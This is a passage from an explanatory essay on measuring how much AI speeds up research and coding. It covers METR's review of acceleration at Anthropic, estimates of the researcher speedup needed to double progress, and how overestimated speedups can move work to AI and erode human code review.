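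Kwa accepts that this could happen to some extent, because coding with AI is fun and people can misjudge how much it helps, as METR's first trial showed. His own central estimate is a gain of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, before counting any help AI gives with other work.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

Anthropic said in a public risk report in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. In a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x.

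METR read the private version and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. Describing that as "not yet 2x" is accurate but gives readers little idea of how close it is.

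The review was part of a larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They published the results on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which all compare the recent pace of improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

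| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same index, other methods of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4x |

The benchmark index combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR offers two explanations for the lower result with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Brinsa adds that most of METR's alternative methods fit the data about equally well, and that the team did not all agree on the 2x figure. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so progress on open-ended work could be slower.

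METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration it saw in October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now test many more ideas because each no longer takes a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

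Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, so the public can rely on an outside judgment as well as Anthropic's. But METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

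### Converting faster researchers into faster progress

The October 2026 polls in the first table were part of the evidence METR saw. Anthropic employees voted with emoji on Slack and on average rated themselves about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the ratings were accurate, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

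Estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress vary more than tenfold:

| Source of the estimate | Researcher speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5x |
| Redwood Research | About 5x |
| Cotra | About 10x |
| Anthropic, in the Mythos Preview system card | About ten times what it observed, or perhaps 40x |

Kwa uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress rises with the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55. Under that formula, a 3.5x speedup for researchers roughly doubles progress.

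Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or roughly 4x to 9x. Cotra then raises this to about 10x because months of faster progress use up the easier ideas and the remaining ones take more work.

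Anthropic's figure is the least clear. It wrote in April 2026 that doubling progress would require a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. If it meant the 4x gain from the staff poll, researchers would have to become 40 times as fast to double progress. Redwood Research thinks a real 40x speedup would far more than double it.

Because of this disagreement, METR's assessment can't show whether Anthropic's staff overestimate their speedup. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, so that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8x. By Kwa's formula, researchers are about 2.9 times as fast, and their estimate of 12x is about four times that. By Cotra's reasoning, they could be about 10 times as fast, which would make their estimate nearly right. Cotra notes the close match but calls the 10x figure very uncertain.

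### Two ways to misread the reports

Taking inflated reports at face value could make a company introduce safeguards too early. By Kwa's formula, a 4x gain, as reported in the March 2026 poll, means AI had made progress 2.1 times as fast, which is over Anthropic's threshold. If the true gain was 1.55x, Redwood Research's figure, progress was only 1.3 times as fast. Restricting research takes money and time, and repeated false alarms could make people ignore a real one. Anthropic also argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets less cautious developers catch up.

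Discounting every report by the 2025 perception gap could hide a real acceleration. It is also unclear how to apply the discount. In the first METR trial, tasks took 1.49 times as long as developers believed (119 ÷ 80), so we could divide a reported speedup factor by 1.49, or we could add the gap of 39 percentage points to the reported time change.

| Reported speedup | Divided by 1.49 | With 39 points added to the time change |
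|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 8.1x | 2.1x |

The two corrections produce the same result for the developers in the trial but very different results for large speedups. The second can't produce an estimate above 2.6x, even if AI did a task instantly, so someone who always applied it would rule out a large acceleration in advance.

There is little reason to expect either correction to fit Anthropic's staff in 2026, who have much better tools and more practice with them than the developers in that trial. Developers can also underestimate their speedup, as they did in Peng and colleagues' trial.

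Sceptics have also greatly underestimated how much AI would accelerate research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. These were forecasts of overall progress, not corrections to a survey.

Anthropic has reasons to prefer both high and low estimates. A large speedup may appeal to investors, while a figure below 2x keeps the company under its own threshold. Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

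Missing an acceleration is probably the more dangerous error, because the faster models improve, the less time there is to correct it. Large gains reported by staff are therefore worth investigating, even if the exact figure is unreliable. Changes in the reported speedup may be more informative than its size. If employees always overstate their speedup by the same proportion, a rise from 2x to 4x still means the real speedup doubled. The medians rose by that much between the Opus 4.6 survey and the March 2026 poll, but Anthropic asked 16 people the first time and 130 the second, so part of the rise may come from who answered.

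## How overestimated speedups move work to AI systems

A company that misjudges how much AI speeds up its research may introduce safeguards too early or too late. Developers and managers who misjudge it may also give AI work that people would have done faster. The argument that overestimated speedups hasten the handover of work to AI has four steps:

1. People believe that AI saves more time than it does.
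2. They decide what to give AI according to that belief, so they hand over some work that takes longer with AI.
3. Their employers plan budgets and staffing around the expected savings.
4. Once the work has moved, people lose the practice and the comparisons that could show them their mistake.

The METR trial of 2025 is good evidence that developers overestimate how much AI speeds up their coding, at least with the tools of the time. The other steps need separate evidence, because a mistaken belief doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. For example, a developer who thinks AI saves 60% of her time when it saves 30% is still right to use it.

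### Why people rely on automation

Psychologists studied reliance on machines long before coding assistants existed, often among pilots and industrial plant operators. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as relying on it too little. They use abuse for cases where designers or managers automate a job without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result. In these terms, a developer misuses AI if she gives it a task she would finish sooner herself. A manager who cuts the time for code review because AI now writes the code may be abusing it.

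In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) explain much of this behaviour through trust. People can't fully understand a complex system, so they let trust guide how much they rely on it. They tend to misuse a system if they trust it more than its abilities justify, and to neglect it if they trust it less than that.

This account doesn't quite fit coding, because developers in the METR trial used AI even though they distrusted its code. But it helps explain why they kept believing that AI sped them up. People correct their trust in a machine by watching how well it performs, as when a pilot sees an autopilot drift off course. Developers can't check AI's speedup this way because they don't see how long the same task would have taken by hand.

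### Developers who were free to ignore AI

Participants in the METR trial could work without AI whenever they didn't expect it to help. A developer who judges this correctly on average will lose time on some tasks but gain more on others, so having AI available shouldn't slow her down overall. This is why Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown.

But they doubt that misjudged speed alone explains why most of the developers kept using Cursor afterwards. Some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. A developer who knowingly gives up speed for comfort isn't making a mistake, and correcting her estimate wouldn't change what she does.

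### A worked example

Suppose a developer makes the same error on every task that METR's participants made on average. They believed AI cut their task time by 20%, when it actually increased it by 19%. The developer therefore expects a task with AI to take only 67% (0.80 ÷ 1.19) of the time it really takes. If she gives AI every task she expects it to speed up, she will use it even on some tasks where it takes up to 1.49 times (1.19 ÷ 0.80) as long as working by hand.

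She has five tasks, each of which would take her 60 minutes by hand.

| Actual time with AI | Time she expects with AI | Does she give it to AI? | Time gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes | 30 minutes gained |
| 50 minutes | 34 minutes | Yes | 10 minutes gained |
| 70 minutes | 47 minutes | Yes | 10 minutes lost |
| 85 minutes | 57 minutes | Yes | 25 minutes lost |
| 100 minutes | 67 minutes | No | None |

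She gives AI the first four tasks and saves 5 minutes in total. If she had judged correctly, she would have given it only the first two and saved 40 minutes.

Now suppose a better model halves all the AI times. Every task is now faster with AI, and the slowest takes 50 minutes. She correctly hands all five to the AI and saves 132.5 minutes. Her estimates are still a third too low, but she no longer loses any time because of the error.

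However, better models don't permanently solve the problem, because she starts to misjudge tasks that were once clearly faster by hand. Suppose she has another task that takes 60 minutes by hand. It would have taken 160 minutes with the old model, and she expected 108, so she did it herself. With the new model it takes 80 minutes, but she expects 54, so she hands it over and loses 20 minutes.

She may also plan badly even when she is right to use AI. She expects the original five tasks to take 113 minutes with the new model, but they take 167.5. If she promises to do other work in the time she expects to save, she will be 55 minutes short.

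Developers' errors about AI speedups vary from task to task. METR's participants could partly tell which tasks AI would help with, and this should have reduced the number they wrongly handed to it.

### Belief and choice in experiments

The experiments by Yu and colleagues on short everyday tasks come closer to showing how beliefs affect use. People who used AI and people who worked by hand both said they chose their method because it was faster. Their optimism was also specific to AI. They expected AI to save about 56 seconds on a task, but expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only 11.

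Speed can't be the whole explanation, though. People also seem to use AI when it is readily available, even for work they would say they prefer to do themselves. In another of the experiments, 498 people could use or ignore a chatbot just below the answer box. They used it for 47% of tasks, whereas people in a separate sample, who only stated a preference, chose AI for 33%. For five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of people said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% of those doing the tasks used it.

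A dislike of mental effort may also contribute to both overestimated speedups and AI use. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* reports that people who dislike thinking hard expected AI to save more time. If they also use AI more to avoid effort, optimism and use will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

In the second survey round of *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, the developers whose main concern was dependence on the tools reported the largest productivity gains. They may depend on AI because it helps them a lot or because they believe it does, and self-reported gains don't show which.

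Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people more optimistic about its speed, and so more likely to use it again. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it more often for the next two. Those who started by hand went on to use AI about as often as a control group that had done no tasks, so starting by hand didn't make them more sceptical. But the researchers observed these choices immediately afterwards, and they concede that people may just have carried on as they had started. It is unknown whether such a loop operates over months of professional work.

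### Expected gains and companies' decisions

The best evidence that companies act on their beliefs about AI comes from an experiment. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave randomly chosen German firms information about documented productivity gains from AI and about adoption in their industry. The firms' expectations rose. A year later they were more likely to be using AI, at least where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

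So higher expectations can lead to more use of AI. But Menkhoff's information was about documented gains, and some firms may have been correcting an estimate that was too low. Adopting AI is also a much smaller step than giving it work that an employee used to do.

*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) found that German tax advisers underestimated how much of their work machines could do. Correcting this raised the advisers' productivity expectations and their reported intentions to adopt AI, but it did not change their short-run hiring plans.

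History News Network's *AI Adoption Looks Widespread Until You Measure It* describes a survey in four countries in which firms had gained about 0.29% in productivity from AI over three years, and executives expected 1.4% over the next three. The executives also expected to employ fewer people, mostly by hiring more slowly. A company that slows its hiring now because of those forecasts is acting on gains that nobody has yet measured, though expecting more from better tools isn't necessarily a mistake.

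In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 finance executives, mostly in late 2025, how AI had changed output per worker, revenue and employment at their companies. They found a gap between the change in output per worker that executives reported and the change in revenue per worker implied by their other answers. The implied change is the change in revenue minus the change in employment. For example, if AI raises revenue by 1% and cuts employment by 0.5%, revenue per worker rises by about 1.5%.

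Executives said that AI had raised output per worker by roughly 2% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue takes time to reflect real improvements, and point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 were close to the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures were forecasts, so the match may show only that executives expected revenue to catch up with what they already believed. According to Fortune (2026), however, Graham, one of the survey's authors, regards the productivity that executives see as more of a wish than a realised fact.

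These beliefs had not led the executives to plan large job cuts. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs in the United States, and half said it would replace no roles. Their AI budgets were also modest. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $300,000.

Other surveys give very different impressions of how many companies plan to cut jobs:

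- In a KPMG survey reported in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 9% of chief executives of large American companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI. Another 55% expected AI to increase their hiring.
- In a Mercer survey reported by Tom's Hardware, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. Only 32% of executives thought their organisation was good at combining people with AI.

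The surveys cover different periods, and Mercer counted even the smallest reduction and included other kinds of automation. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of large cuts, though it suggests that many chief executives expect to replace people before their companies have learned to work well with AI.

Companies that have already cut jobs don't seem to have waited for AI to produce results. Angelo (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions didn't correlate with a higher return on investment. We would expect a correlation if companies usually cut jobs only after AI had produced results. The companies may have cut jobs because they hoped AI would produce results later, but the cuts may also have had little to do with AI.

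Many companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers reported by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders take it better than financial constraints. A company's public explanation is therefore poor evidence of what its managers believed.

Large reported gains don't necessarily lead to layoffs either. In Gartner's *Forget Layoffs*, about a third of teams using AI reported high productivity gains, and none of those gains led to a net reduction in headcount. Chen and Stratton rule out a decline of more than 2.9% in total employment at firms that adopted coding agents. If firms are replacing developers because they overestimate AI, the effect was too small to appear in those records by March 2026.

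Some companies have cut jobs too early and had to reverse the decision. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and cancelled the cuts. The mistake became clear within weeks because both sides could count calls. A software team that cuts staff too early may have no equally clear number to check.

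Layoffs could also undo some of the gain companies hope for. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employee reviews alongside companies' finances, AI investments and layoff announcements. They argue that cutting jobs in the name of AI makes employees more hostile to it, and that employees' attitude is one of the best predictors of whether AI raises a firm's productivity. But struggling companies may both lay people off and have unhappy staff, so it is hard to establish from such records that the layoffs caused the hostility.

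### Displacing people for little gain

Economists have a separate reason to worry about small gains from automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) distinguishes several effects of automation on demand for labour. Machines take over tasks, which reduces demand for the people who did them. Lower costs make the economy more productive, which raises demand for workers in other tasks. New tasks for people can also appear.

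The balance depends on how much automation saves. Suppose a piece of work costs $100 when a person does it. If a machine does it for $40, the $60 saving can lower prices and pay for other work. If the machine costs $98, the person still loses the work, but the saving is only $2. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they are good enough for firms to adopt but hardly better than the workers they replace.

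In this account, a firm automates only when doing so reduces its costs, so automation always brings at least a small gain. But a firm that misjudges AI may gain nothing. If it expects the $100 piece of work to cost $80 with AI, and the true cost is $119, it displaces the worker and loses $19. Such a firm should eventually lose out to competitors, but that could take a long time if the extra cost comes from other employees spending hours checking and repairing AI's work, and nobody records those hours as a cost of AI.

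Baslandze and colleagues found larger implied productivity gains at firms that used AI mainly to develop products or to reach and serve customers. Each of these aims was associated with about one percentage point more productivity growth for 2026. Firms that wanted to reduce labour costs showed no clear additional gain. These are associations based on the finance executives' own estimates, but they give little support to the idea that a company must cut staff to benefit from AI.

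### When nobody counts the review

An estimate that leaves out review time can weaken oversight even if AI does save time. Suppose a team has 200 hours a week for coding and each change takes an hour by hand, including review. With AI, a developer can produce a change in 20 minutes, but a colleague needs another 25 minutes to review it properly. Each change then takes 45 minutes in total, so the team could complete 267 changes a week instead of 200.

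The developers tell their manager that a change now takes 20 minutes, so he plans for 600 changes a week. Producing that many would use all 200 hours and leave no time for review. If the team compromises on 400 changes, it has only 10 minutes to review each one instead of 25, even though nobody decided to review them less carefully.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* argues that organisations rarely allow for the work of checking AI output when they estimate what AI will save. In medicine, for example, Microsoft advertised that its tool for writing doctors' notes saved five minutes per patient visit. An evaluation found that it saved about 46 seconds per patient, and that doctors spent more time on records after hours. A clinic with 20 visits a day that believed the advertisement would expect to save 100 minutes a day but would save about 15. If it filled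 the difference with appointments, doctors would have less time to check the notes.

The review also recommends subtracting the hours of human oversight from the expected benefit before a project starts. This would correct the plan in the example if the team knew how long proper review takes.

Often one person saves time by using AI and someone else has to check the result. *Vibe Coding* describes how AI-written bug reports overwhelmed the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's creator ended a six-year-old scheme that paid people to find security flaws. A sender could produce a report quickly and truthfully say that AI had saved time, but a maintainer had to work out whether the flaw existed. The Rust programming language project went further and banned contributions from people who had let AI write code they didn't understand.

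*AIDev* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes experiments in which developers who knew that code came from AI searched for more information and checked the code more, though they also found the work more mentally demanding. This extra care takes time, and a team that overestimates how much time AI saves will leave reviewers too little.

Teams can also give AI the review itself, and with it part of the decision about what to accept. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviews became much more common while human reviews became rarer. In May 2026, according to *Vibe Coding*, three developers ran about a hundred agents to review every change, issue and pull request in a project. Their bill for 30 days was $1.3 million, which they defended as a deliberate cost of working this way. They must have known about that cost, so mistaken beliefs about savings don't explain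 every case where people stop reviewing AI's work.

### Losing the comparison

A mistaken belief about AI speedups is easier to correct while some people still work without AI. By METR's second trial, many developers were withholding tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and METR expects this to get worse as AI improves. The developers may be right to prefer AI, but when they withhold these tasks, researchers lose evidence they could use to check.

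In early 2026, developers were still far from handing all their coding to AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits at the time, but this figure leaves out other agents and AI code that people submitted under their own names.

When access to AI is interrupted, researchers can compare work with and without it even if they don't run a trial. *AIDev* describes research that estimated a 6.4% fall in productivity during a temporary regional restriction on access to language models. Nobody had to volunteer to work without AI, so enthusiasts were less able to opt out.

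Losing access to AI can slow a developer down by more than AI originally sped her up. Suppose a task takes her 60 minutes by hand and 55 with AI. After a year of using AI, she is out of practice, and the task takes her 75 minutes by hand but still 55 with AI. Working without AI would now add 20 minutes, although AI originally saved her only five. Her belief that AI saves her a lot of time has become true, partly because she has become slower without it.

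There is some evidence that such a loss of skill can happen. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* describes a randomized trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for the others. In a study of software engineering, AI impaired people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Both studies tested people who were learning something new, and experienced developers may keep their skills much longer. But reviewers of AI code need to be able to read and debug it, so losing these skills would weaken oversight and make it harder to return to working by hand.

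Frustration alone doesn't seem to make developers take work back from AI systems. *AIDev* cites research in which frustration with AI tools was common but rarely led people to abandon them. A developer who wrongly believes that a frustrating tool saves her time has a reason to keep using it.

### Other reasons for the handover

Much of the handover would probably have happened without any mistake. AI now saves time in many settings, and in the worked example, handing over all five tasks was the right choice with a model that was twice as fast. Even a developer with perfect judgement would have given AI far more work in late 2026 than in early 2025. Overestimation can explain only the additional work that developers would have kept for themselves if they had known the true times.

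Managers also differ in how willing they are to delegate. Buteau summarises research by Colaiacovo and Koning on 199 startup founders, whose adoption of AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on their beliefs about what AI could do. So two founders with the same opinion of a model may give it very different amounts of work.

Pressure from employers can matter more than a developer's own beliefs. An engineer whose company expects her to double her pull requests has a reason to use AI even if she doubts that it saves time. But the executive who set the target presumably believed that AI made it achievable, so management's mistaken beliefs may still lead engineers to use AI. Competition puts similar pressure on companies. In Menkhoff's experiment, firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how widely their industry had adopted it.

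Some mistaken beliefs slow the handover. The German tax advisers underestimated how much of their work machines could do, and freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial underestimated how much time they had saved. The finance executives' common reasons for not investing in AI included untrained staff, privacy worries and a belief that the technology was not yet mature. Wittig and colleagues found that studies of coding assistants often report gains in speed or output alongside critical opinions of the tool. A developer who is faster with AI but dislikes its code may give it less work than she should, so it isn't clear that mistaken beliefs speed up the handover overall.

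No study has tracked the whole sequence from a developer's overestimate, to the tasks she gives AI, to her employer's decisions about staff and review. Menkhoff's experiment links firms' beliefs to adoption, and the experiments by Yu and colleagues link experience with AI to later use, but none of these experiments involved professional developers known to have overestimated their speedup.

No published experiment appears to have shown developers their own measured times and then recorded whether they used AI less. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting people's beliefs directly but did not test this. METR's own staff knew about the 2025 trial and still used AI. Seven of them produced more than 5,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code, though by then they may well have been right to use it.
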